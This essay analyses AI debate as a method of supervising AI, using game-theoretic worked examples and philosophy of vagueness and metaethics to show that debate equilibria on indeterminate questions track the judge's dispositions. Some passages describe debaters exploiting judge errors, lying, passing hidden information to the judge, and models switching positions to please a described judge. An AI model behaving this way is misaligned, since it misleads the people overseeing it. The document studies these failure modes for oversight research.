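# What the equilibrium of an AI debate means when the question has no determinate answer

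## How a debate game works and where it assumes a correct answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence on questions whose answers are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and training rewards each debater only for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They reasoned that people can often judge work they could not do themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but may miss subtle flaws in an answer. Another AI system could point out those flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. They therefore proposed letting two systems respond to each other until a person has enough information to decide.

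Debate is an active research programme in 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model through debate and found that it exploited its judge's mistakes less than a model trained without an opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) found that debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In theoretical work, Li, Xun and colleagues (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026) designed rules under which honesty is each debater's best strategy for a certain class of problems.

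Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems, and Carro and colleagues used scientific claims, so in both cases the experimenters knew the right answer. People may want to debate other things. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, list among their examples which restaurant to visit and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. It is less obvious that those questions have a determinate answer, meaning one that some fact makes correct however the debate goes. A question with no determinate answer is an indeterminate question. (A question whose answer nobody happens to know is still determinate.)

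### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

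Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. But the reward depends on the judge's decision, which is not separately checked against the truth.

Unlike lawyers in a courtroom, debaters choose which answer to defend. Both may choose the same one, and they should if telling the truth wins. A follow-up paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), adds that ties would then be common between strong debaters, because disagreeing with a true statement would lose. After training, a user can skip the argument and stop once the debaters have stated their answers. The user then receives the answer that training has favoured, so it matters which answers win.

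### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the debate ends there and the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, Alice has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob will name a better one and win. Two moves are enough to search a very long list of destinations, even though the judge compares only two of them.

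Real judges miss things, so the debaters make statements to point them out. Bob's answer, Bali, sounds warmer than Alice's answer, Alaska, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through. If she does, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

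This debate leaves out nearly everything relevant, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and jet lag. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. A reader has reason to trust that path because strong debaters chose it. If Alice knows the tree well, she picks the line of attack most likely to succeed, so if she loses on passports, she would have done no better by complaining about the heat. Bob chooses his replies in the same way, so a reader of one transcript learns something about debates that never took place. This inference is weaker when the debaters are less skilled, because a poor debater may lose on passports only because it never thought of the heat.

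*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* goes a little further with the same example. It infers from a win for Bali on the passport line that other debates would also have gone to Bali, and "thus that Bali is the correct answer". Strong play supports the inference about other debates, which predicts how this judge would rule, but strong play alone is not enough to support the conclusion about the vacations themselves.

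### Equilibrium, value and the minimax theorem

"Strong play" has an exact meaning in game theory. A strategy is a plan for what to say at every point the debate might reach. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each debater, such that neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. Play is optimal when both debaters follow equilibrium strategies.

Calculating an equilibrium requires knowing how the judge would react to every possible transcript. These reactions are described by the judge function, a rule, known or not, that maps each transcript to the probability that the judge picks Alice. Kovařík and Carey similarly treat the judge as a parameter of the game, not as a third player with its own aims. The debaters' winning probabilities add up to one instead of zero, but this does not change the equilibria, as Kenton and colleagues note for their own rewards.

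Now let $P(x,y)$ be Alice's probability of winning when she plays strategy $x$ and Bob plays $y$, where either may choose at random among several plans. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_{x}\min_{y} P(x,y) \;=\; v \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x} P(x,y).$$

On the left, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob picks the reply that hurts her most, so the left side is the most she can guarantee herself. On the right, Bob commits first, so the right side is the lowest he can hold her to. The left side cannot exceed the right because replying to a known strategy is never a disadvantage. As Etessami (2026) points out in the lecture notes *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, the surprising part is that the two sides are equal. This equality is the minimax theorem, and $v$ is the value of the game.

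The theorem requires finitely many plans for each player and a real number for each pair of plans. A debate with a limited number of statements of limited length meets both conditions. Every equilibrium gives the same value, though the strategies can differ. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how a debater could exploit this by choosing winning arguments that also convey unrelated information to the judge.

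### Working backward through three moves

Randomising matters when the debaters choose their answers simultaneously. After that, they speak in turn, each seeing all the earlier moves, so optimal play can be found more simply by backward induction. *Games of Perfect Information & Games on Graphs* (Etessami, 2026) presents this as an algorithm that starts at the ends of the game tree and carries values back to the beginning.

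Suppose Alice has answered Alaska, Bob has answered Bali, and three statements remain, made by Alice, Bob and Alice in that order. With two options at each turn, there are eight possible transcripts. The probabilities are made up.

| Alice opens | Bob replies | Alice closes | Chance the judge picks Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passport | Use expedited service | That costs too much | 0.4 |
| No passport | Use expedited service | It is often late | 0.3 |
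| No passport | Reschedule the trip | Your leave dates are fixed | 0.7 |
| No passport | Reschedule the trip | Fares will go up | 0.5 |
| Bali is too hot | You prefer hot to cold | Alaska is warm in summer | 0.3 |
| Bali is too hot | You prefer hot to cold | Not as hot as this | 0.2 |
| Bali is too hot | It isn't always hot | It is when you're going | 0.6 |
| Bali is too hot | It isn't always hot | It is humid too | 0.5 |

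We can solve the game backward from Alice's closing statement, where she takes the better option in each pair. This leaves her with a 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.6 chance of winning. Bob moves just before her and wants that chance to be low. If she opened with the passport, he chooses expedited service (0.4 instead of 0.7). If she opened with the heat, he says that the traveller prefers hot to cold (0.3 instead of 0.6). Alice therefore opens with the passport. The value of the game is 0.4, and Bali wins six times in ten.

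Half of the transcripts in the table would have given Alice at least an even chance, but Bob's replies prevent the debate from reaching them. One well-played debate is therefore evidence that neither debater could have done better by playing differently, not that every other transcript favours Bali.

If the judge were very impressed by the complaint about cost, the number in the first row would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. Bob would then prefer to suggest rescheduling, and Alice would win with probability 0.7. This change in the judge alone would flip the verdict to Alaska, even though the destinations and the price of a passport are the same as before.

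No one can draw up such a table for a real debate. Etessami uses chess as an example. Even a tree about 200 moves deep with five options at each turn has some $5^{200}$ positions, so nobody knows the game's value, although it has one. Irving and colleagues hoped to approximate optimal play through self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, as the best Go programs had done, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed this would converge. They imagined that training could fail by falling into a cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying.

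### The step that needs a correct answer

Nothing in the calculation so far favours honesty. Irving and colleagues add their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They don't spell out the argument that leads from the claim to this result, but it is short.

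Suppose the rules treat the debaters alike, for instance by drawing lots for who speaks first, so that each can secure an even chance of winning, and suppose Alice's equilibrium strategy is to give a false answer. By the central claim, Bob can refute it, and the judge will side with him more often than not. In equilibrium Bob plays his best reply, so Alice wins less than half the time. But if she gave the true answer, Bob could beat it only by lying, and she could refute the lie, so she would have at least an even chance. She therefore gains by switching, which means the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

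The argument depends on a correct answer at the point where Alice switches, because she must have an answer to switch to that no honest objection can defeat. On an indeterminate question there may be none, since Bob can make true and damaging points about Alaska, and Alice can do the same about Bali. Debate could still keep the supporting statements honest while leaving the answer open. How long expedited passport service takes is a matter of fact even if the best vacation isn't, so a debater who misstates it still risks exposure.

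The two-move version of the vacation debate relies on the same assumption. Alice has a winning opening if the judge's comparisons put one destination at the top. We can call that destination correct only if the comparisons also track some fact about the destinations or the traveller.

Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model explicitly separates the debaters' rewards from the truth of their answers. One function, $u$, assigns rewards based on the transcript and whatever the judge checks. Another, $\tau$, measures how far an answer deviates from the truth. The debaters try to maximise only their rewards under $u$, and $\tau$ is used afterwards to score the result. Kovařík and Carey call a debate "truth promoting" if optimal play produces only answers with zero deviation. Removing $\tau$ would leave all the equilibria unchanged, but it would no longer make sense to ask whether the debate promotes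 truth. For the restaurant question, they suggest letting $\tau$ be the diner's dissatisfaction at each restaurant. That is a reasonable choice, and it gives the question a determinate answer by stipulating what would make an answer correct. The theorems about debate, from the 2018 result on the complexity class PSPACE to the one by Li and colleagues, also assume that there is a correct answer.

The first experiment also assumed a correct answer. Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit an image showed, before a judge that saw only a few of its pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. This is decent evidence that honesty can have an advantage when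 every image has a correct label.

### Equilibrium without truth

Optimal play can miss the true answer even where one exists. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) models debaters who know the truth and solves the game by backward induction. In a long enough debate between two debaters over two possible answers, both give the answer that is slightly easier to support with evidence, whether it is true or false, even if they mildly prefer the human to choose the other one.

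In a starker case, Irving and colleagues say that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The game still has an equilibrium. If the judge finds "heads" a little easier to believe, both debaters should say heads, whichever way the coin landed.

In the coin example, the verdict fails to reflect a fact. An indeterminate question has no such fact, but the minimax theorem still applies. The theorem takes a number for each pair of plans, and the judge function supplies those numbers whether or not they reflect anything besides the judge's own dispositions. Neither the theorem nor its proof refers to truth. A debate about an indeterminate question therefore has an equilibrium and a value like any other. Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by showing that a question is too hard to settle, but under the basic rules the judge must still name a winner.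 The transcript may look just like one about a mathematics problem, including the losing debater's resignation, and someone who sees only that Bali won cannot tell whether the question had a correct answer.

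## Deciding in what sense a question lacks an answer

A verdict doesn't show whether the question had a determinate answer, but whoever sets the question can examine it before the debate starts.

The simplest way to sort questions is by whether they have a ground truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted the sketch online, the writer Wei Dai worried in the comments that people do philosophy slowly and are hard to talk out of bad ideas, and that a debate may present its judge with questions the judge has never considered. One reply distinguished questions for which "there is a ground truth but it's expensive to compute" from questions with no ground truth, which people can only settle by deliberating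 about what they want. The reply put ethics and decision theory in the second group.

Martín Soto most likely wrote that reply. Its author mentions drafting a post on updatelessness, a topic in decision theory on which Soto had published two posts in 2024, and the sketch's acknowledgements thank Soto. Soto expected that hard-to-obtain ground truths would cause trouble on technical topics sooner than in philosophy, and saw the lack of a ground truth as a separate problem from getting debate to work.

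Debate designers need a finer division than this. A question about a coin hidden under a cup has a ground truth that takes almost no computation, yet debaters cannot establish it by arguing. "Is the King of France bald?" lacks a straight answer for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants.

### Eight test questions

To use the table, the reader asks the test questions in order and stops at the first "yes". If the debated question can be repaired at that point, the reader repairs it and starts again from the top.

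| Test question | Case | Example | What an honest debater would assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the question assume something untrue? | False presupposition | Is the King of France bald? | France has no king. |
| Could the asker settle it by adding a detail? | Underspecified question | Does a passport take more than two weeks? | Yes with standard service, no with expedited service. |
| Would enough work on the available information settle it? | Costly answer | Is the number of primes below $2^{200}$ even? | "Yes" or "no" if it has worked this out, otherwise "I don't know". |
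| Does evidence exist that would settle it, but that the judge cannot see? | Withheld evidence | Did the coin land heads? | Whatever it saw, and that the judge cannot check. |
| Do people who know all the measurements still hesitate over whether a word applies? | Vague term | Is a man of 1.8 metres tall? | He is a borderline case. |
| With all the facts in, would a slight improvement to either option still fail to make it the better one? | Incomparable options, or options on a par | Which is the better vacation, Alaska or Bali? | Neither is better, and they are not equally good. |
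| Does naming a standard give the asker what they wanted? | Dependence on standards | Is it rude to eat with your hands? | In some places yes, in others no. |
| Does the asker want to know which standard is right, when nothing makes one right? | No moral fact | Is it wrong to eat meat? | No fact makes either answer correct. |

Experimenters often assign each debater one of two opposing answers. For a game about whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, Irving and colleagues suggest choosing sides at random so that one player has to lie. If the questions in the table were debated this way, an honest debater could defend one of the two answers about the primes, or about the coin if it had seen the coin. For the other six questions, an honest debater would assert neither answer.

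Real questions often fail several tests in turn. One example, from Kovařík and Carey, is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. The question doesn't specify who should benefit or over how many years. If the asker supplies both details, the effects on wages and public budgets are matters of fact, though hard to establish. Suppose the debaters establish them, and one policy raises incomes while the other reunites more families. People may still find that neither policy is better, or rank the two differently because they apply different standards.

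### Questions that someone can repair

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, uses "The King of France is bald" to show that it can be unclear whether a claim is true. Bertrand Russell counted the sentence as false because, on his analysis, it asserts among other things that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that without a king the question of truth doesn't arise. On Russell's analysis, a debater assigned "no" would be defending a true answer, but most judges would take "no" to mean that the king has hair.

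Barnes and Christiano solve this by having the judge decide which of two answers is better, instead of whether a claim is true. "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes" or "no", so it should win if a debater can give it. If the only options are "yes" and "no", the judge has to choose between two misleading answers.

A question about passports that doesn't mention the type of service is easier to fix, because the asker can say which one they meant. Debaters can also exploit ambiguity in their own arguments. In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute,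 so it can't tailor its reply. This establishes what the debater meant, but not what the asker meant.

The only obstacle to counting the primes is the amount of work. Irving and colleagues consider counting all the primes up to $2^n$. The fastest method they cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for $n = 200$. In a debate, Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half that he disputes and Alice splits it again. After about 200 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob cannot win if Alice told the truth from the start. The judge does very little work, but the debaters still have to know the counts.

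Debate can't handle the coin, although it looks simpler. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge small parts of material that is too large to read in full, such as one region of a huge image, provided that what they reveal cannot be a lie. If nobody reveals the coin, a debater who saw heads can honestly say "heads", but a liar can say "tails" just as convincingly. More rounds of argument would not fix this, but letting the judge look at the coin would.

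### Vague terms

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates borderline cases that a further test would settle from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, and if the result is close to the limit, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle whether he is obese. Whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him is also a borderline case. Declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head" would replace the question with a different one that sounds the same. A debater might well try this by persuading the judge to adopt whichever definition favours its side. The verdict would then be correct under that definition but would not answer the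 original question.

"Child" is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can say which they meant. The second sense is also vague because it has no exact age limit, and a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Cross-examination of the kind that Barnes and Christiano propose can therefore expose an ambiguity, but when a term is vague, there is no hidden meaning to expose.

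Philosophers disagree about what is going on in borderline cases. Supervaluationists start from the many ways of making a vague term precise. One sharpening of "tall" might set the limit at 1.79 metres and another at 1.81. A sharpening is admissible if it respects the clear cases, so a limit of 1.2 metres is out. The rule is then:

- a statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening;
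- it is false if it is false on every admissible sharpening;
- otherwise it is neither true nor false.

A man of 1.8 metres is tall on the first sharpening but not on the second, so "He is tall" is neither true nor false. "Either he is tall or he is not" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. A drawback of the theory is that "There is an exact height at which people become tall" also comes out true on every sharpening, although it is not true of any particular height that people become tall there. Critics find it hard to see what a supervaluationist means by asserting such a sentence.

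Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp limit and that we can't know where it is. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. If you know that a person of some exact age in days is a child, then a person one day older must be a child too, because otherwise you were right only by luck. So when someone is on their last day of childhood, nobody can know that they are still a child. Hartry Field objects that no rational person could fear having just passed the threshold of old age. If competent speakers can't make sense of that fear, perhaps they know that there is no such threshold.

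An honest supervaluationist would say that neither "tall" nor "not tall" is true of the man, and an honest epistemicist would say that one of them is true but nobody can know which. Both would refuse to defend either answer outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that debaters in such disputes "should be agnostic". On the epistemicist view, the question has a determinate answer, but unlike in the coin case, no further evidence could reveal it.

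Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro are more permissive, and think that one competent speaker can call the man tall and another can deny it without either being mistaken. Both assigned answers would then be honest, as long as each debater conceded that the other's was also permissible. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that people normally become less confident in what they said when they learn that a case is borderline, but not when they learn that a word has a second correct spelling.

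"Borderline" also seems to have borderline cases of its own. If so, the test for vagueness will sometimes give no clear result.

### Options on a par

Alaska and Bali may pose a different problem. Each is better in some ways, and a traveller who knows everything relevant about both may still not find either one better overall. It is tempting to call this a tie, but there is an argument against doing so. Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument, and other philosophers had used versions of it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives its general form, which applies to the two vacations as follows:

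1. Neither Alaska nor Bali is better than the other.
2. Alaska with a $50 discount is better than Alaska at full price.
3. Alaska with a $50 discount is still not better than Bali.

If Alaska and Bali were equally good, anything better than Alaska would also be better than Bali. Step 2 would then make the discounted trip better than Bali, which contradicts step 3. So the trips are not equally good, even though neither is better. All three steps must use the same basis of comparison, such as how good the trip would be for this traveller overall. If the asker cares only about price, comparing the two prices answers the question.

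Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the sculptor before, and so on back to Michelangelo. Several philosophers have questioned this argument, which relies on a long chain of small steps. Such chains are known to fail with vague terms. For example, if one more day never turns a child into an adult, then a hundred-year-old is still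 a child.

John Broome thinks the apparent gap between better and worse is vagueness, so it is neither true nor false that Alaska is better than Bali. Suppose instead that some trips were definitely neither better nor worse than Bali. Since "better" is vague, there should be trips at the edge of that group for which it is false that Bali is better and unsettled whether the trip is better. But Broome holds that if it is false that one thing is better than another, and not false that the second is better than the first, then the second is better. The trips at the edge would then be better than Bali, so the group could not have a vague edge. Critics have produced many counterexamples to Broome's principle. Other defenders of the vagueness reading argue instead that it is simpler, because everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague.

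Donald Regan holds that, of any two well-specified things, either one is better or they are precisely equal. If he is right, people who can't rank the vacations have missed something, and the question has an answer that is hard to find. The small-improvement test can't rule this out by itself, because a $50 improvement may also fail to settle the choice for a traveller who is merely unsure which trip is better.

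The honest answer depends on which of these views is correct. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice arguing that the vacation question is hard to answer because the destinations are "too dissimilar to compare", and they treat this as an admission of ignorance. But if the trips are on a par, Alice may know everything about them. She should then say that neither is better, which is a stronger claim than "I don't know". Barnes and Christiano suggest asking the judge for the better answer, but this helps only if "neither is better" is one of the options. A judge who must choose between "Alaska" and "Bali" has to rank one trip above the other even though neither is better.

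A verdict for Bali could still be useful as advice, because one common account of rational choice requires only that the chosen option be no worse than the others, and Bali meets that condition. But following a series of such verdicts can leave a traveller worse off. If one verdict is for Bali over discounted Alaska and a later one is for full-price Alaska over Bali, a traveller who follows both will swap the discounted trip for the same trip at full price.

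### Moral questions

Whether it is rude to eat with your hands depends on local custom, and most people who ask would be satisfied to learn the custom. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat may want to know which standard is right, not just what various standards permit. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could make one standard right.

Wen, a philosopher at New York University, describes a common pair of intuitions, that killing one person to save a billion is permissible and that killing one person to save five is not. Suppose one debater has to answer "yes" and the other "no" to the question "Is it permissible to kill one person to save five?" Four positions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, lead to four different views of that debate.

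| Position | What it implies | What an honest debater would assert | How the question is sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | A fact that does not depend on anyone's attitudes makes one answer correct. | The correct answer, if it knows it | Costly answer |
| Relativism | An answer is correct only relative to some standard. | "No by this standard, yes by that one" | Dependence on standards |
| Expressivism | Moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. | An attitude, without claiming that an independent fact supports it | No moral fact |
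| Error theory | Moral claims try to describe facts, but the facts do not exist. | "Nothing is morally permissible or forbidden" | False presupposition |

Expressivism is the hardest of these to apply to a debate. Many expressivists call moral claims true, meaning little more than that they accept them. Two debaters with different attitudes could therefore take opposite sides and both be sincere. It is also unclear whose attitudes an AI debater should express. It could speak for the judge, perhaps by predicting what the judge would accept in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting general principles and particular judgments to fit each other.

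Realism doesn't guarantee that every moral question has an answer, because moral terms can be vague too. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a billion, there should be some number of people saved at which the killing becomes permissible, but it is hard to believe in an exact number. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* gives the example of a zygote that develops in an artificial incubator into a child able to survive on its own. At some point we assign it a higher moral status than a cat, but it seems odd to suppose it acquires this status in a specific millisecond.

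A supervaluationist can say that each admissible sharpening of "permissible" sets a different minimum number. All of them permit the killing for a billion and forbid it for five, but they may differ for a thousand. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that realists can't attribute moral vagueness to language in this way and must accept that the world itself is vague. Schoenfield objects that if a small change in how people use "permissible" would change what the word refers to, we could resolve hard moral questions by analysing enough data about language. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) replies that such data might not give a determinate result. Schoenfield also rejects accounts on which the reference would stay fixed, but the 2019 paper replies that this argument already assumes that moral vagueness would survive in a perfect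 language.

*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) defends the remaining option, that moral terms have sharp limits we don't know. An honest debater who agreed would say that one of the two answers about a thousand people is correct and that it can't tell which. If Schoenfield is right, the debater should say instead that there is no fact to find, however carefully we define our terms. On either view, the debater could still give definite answers about five people and about a billion. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* quotes Aristotle's advice to be content with indicating the truth roughly in ethics, and contrasts it with Socrates' calculation in the *Republic* that the just and unjust man differ in pleasure by a factor of 729.

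The sorting procedure can't settle these disputes. A realist and an expressivist could agree on every fact about a case and every rule of the debate, and still disagree about whether the verdict could be mistaken. In the comment thread, Dai and Soto split in a similar way over decision theory. Dai wrote that proposed formal solutions had turned out to be flawed, which suggests that there is something to get right, while Soto counted decision theory among the questions with no ground truth. A preliminary debate on whether the question has an answer would probably not help much, because its result would depend on the judge's metaethical leanings. A designer can instead work out what an honest debater would assert on each plausible view, and check whether the rules allow all those assertions.

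UK AISI's sketch avoids some of this by limiting the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. This removes most disputes about moral facts, but other indeterminate questions remain. The system would help prioritise research directions, and two directions can be on a par. The sketch also suggests debating whether a finished research paper is "informative relative to the original question", and some papers will be borderline.

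## Working out what optimal play settles on

Even when the rules exclude every answer an honest debater could give, the debaters still argue and the judge still names a winner. For small games, we can calculate who wins. The result depends on how the judge reacts, which statements the rules permit, who speaks first and, in some cases, luck during training.

### The cat that looks like a dog

Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a photo shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photo, but each debater may reveal one pixel. In informal games the honest player usually won, because a lie about one part of the picture was hard to reconcile with the parts around it.

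A critic of debate later changed the animal in the image to one that, according to the caption, is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. Revealing pixels no longer helps, because the debaters agree on all the facts. The winner depends on whether the judge defines an animal by its genes or by its looks and behaviour, so the debaters compete over which definition the judge will adopt.

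If the asker wanted to know which vaccines the animal needs, they could make the question determinate by saying so. Suppose instead that the asker has no particular purpose and that nothing else makes one definition correct.

Alice has to argue for "cat" and Bob for "dog", and Carol judges. Each debater makes one of two statements without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the probability that Carol says "cat". The numbers are made up.

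| | Bob: "It looks like a dog" | Bob: "It behaves like a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: "It has a cat's genes" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alice: "Some cats behave like dogs" | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Carol thinks looks can mislead, so an argument from genes usually beats one from looks. She takes behaviour more seriously, unless Alice points out that some cats behave like dogs.

Neither debater can safely stick to one statement. If Alice always cites genes, Bob should talk about behaviour, which lowers her score to 0.5. Alice should then say that some cats behave like dogs (0.8), Bob should switch to looks (0.4), and Alice should go back to genes (0.9). Since this cycle never ends, an equilibrium has to involve randomising.

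Suppose Alice cites genes with probability $p$. Her chance of winning is then

- $0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p$ if Bob mentions looks;
- $0.5p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.3p$ if Bob mentions behaviour.

Bob will use whichever statement gives Alice the lower chance of winning, so she does best at $p = 1/2$, where the two lines cross. This guarantees her a 0.65 chance of winning, more than she could guarantee by always making the same statement. If Bob mentions looks with probability $q$, Alice wins with probability $0.5 + 0.4q$ when she cites genes and $0.8 - 0.4q$ when she doesn't. Both equal 0.65 at $q = 3/8$, so the value of the game is 0.65 and "cat" wins about two debates in three.

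If we replace Carol with Dan, who is 0.3 less likely to say "cat" whatever the debaters say, the table has 0.6 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Subtracting the same amount from every cell doesn't change which statement is the better reply to each of the opponent's, so Alice still mixes half and half and Bob still mixes 3/8 and 5/8. But the value is now 0.35, and "dog" wins about two debates in three.

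The debaters say the same things equally often in front of both judges, so someone who read a thousand transcripts with the verdicts removed could not tell whether Carol or Dan was the judge. The training history might not help either. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) points out that adding a constant to the payoffs does not change how the players' strategies move under a standard family of learning rules.

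If the animal had been an ordinary cat, we could say that Dan was biased and look for a better judge. But here Carol and Dan know all the facts, and neither has made a mistake. This is judge-fitting, where the result of play depends only on what this judge is disposed to accept. That disposition need not concern the question. Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that judges may reward valuable answers to other questions.

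Language models may adapt their positions to the judge even without debate training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models which side of a moral dilemma or other subjective question they would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side when given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their earlier answer, but rarely switched without the description.

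### Changing the rules of the same debate

The result also depends on the rules, because they determine which transcripts can occur. In the next table, Carol and Dan are the same as before and only the rules change. Each number is the probability that the judge says "cat" under optimal play.

| Rules | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters choose at the same time | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The same, but Alice may not mention genes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
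| The same, but Alice may not say that some cats behave like dogs | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, but Bob may not mention looks | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same, but Bob may not mention behaviour | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Alice speaks first and Bob hears her | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bob speaks first and Alice hears him | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A designer might have a good reason to forbid statements about genes, such as the judge being unable to check laboratory results. With Carol, that rule turns a likely win for "cat" into a likely win for "dog". A word limit could have the same effect if the point about genes takes longer to explain. Restrictions can also lead to the wrong answer about an ordinary cat, but there the designer can try the rules on photos with known answers and keep the version that gets most of them right. The designer can't run that test for an animal whose label depends on the definition.

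Turn order changes Carol's probability by 0.3. If Alice opens with genes, Bob replies with behaviour. If Bob opens with behaviour, Alice replies that some cats behave like dogs.

Order also mattered in the experiment on handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues, where there was a correct answer. With six pixels, the honest program won 67.4% of games moving first and 81.5% moving second when the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance. When it did have to, the honest program won 87.4% moving first and 90.4% moving second, so the order effect shrank from 14 points to 3. The honest program won most games in either order, but with the ambiguous animal, nothing comparable keeps one answer ahead when the order changes.

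### A judge who follows the last speaker

Suppose the judge always sides with whoever spoke last. Every cell of the table is then 1 if Alice speaks last and 0 if Bob does, so nothing the debaters say affects the outcome.

Real judges are less extreme, although Carro and colleagues found in a 2025 study that an AI judge tended to favour the second speaker. To avoid this, they had both debaters write at the same time in their 2026 debates about scientific claims.

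Irving and colleagues consider debate to have failed if each new statement still swings the judge at the end. They suggest asking the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles. On a factual question, the swings should stop once the debaters reach something the judge can check. On the vacation question they might not, because the traveller would endorse either answer. After Alice promotes Alaska's wilderness, the traveller may sincerely conclude "I've always been an explorer", and after Bob promotes Bali's temples, "I've always loved history".

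Irving and colleagues list three ways to remove any advantage that comes from turn order. The debaters can make their statements simultaneously, they can hold two debates with the order reversed, or one side can get a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points that the second player receives in Go. Holding two debates is probably the most informative on an indeterminate question, because a judge who follows the last speaker will give each debater one win, and the verdicts will visibly cancel out. All three remedies make the contest fairer to the debaters, but none of them gives an indeterminate question an answer. Carol would still prefer "cat" if the debaters made their statements simultaneously, and setting a handicap large enough to cancel her preference would just be another way of choosing the result.

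### A judge who doesn't care

Now suppose the judge says "cat" with probability 0.5 whatever the debaters say. Neither debater can gain by changing strategy, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The value is 0.5, but we can't use it to predict what the debaters will say.

Training still produces some particular behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever it did before a win. If Alice wins several early debates by chance after citing genes, she will cite genes more often, and no later reward will systematically reverse the habit. These chance effects cancel out on average over many training runs, but any single run drifts. A gene variant with no effect on survival can spread through a small population by luck in a similar way. Two developers who train the same model with the same judge but different random numbers may therefore get debaters with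 different habits, or with different answers if the rules let debaters choose which answer to defend.

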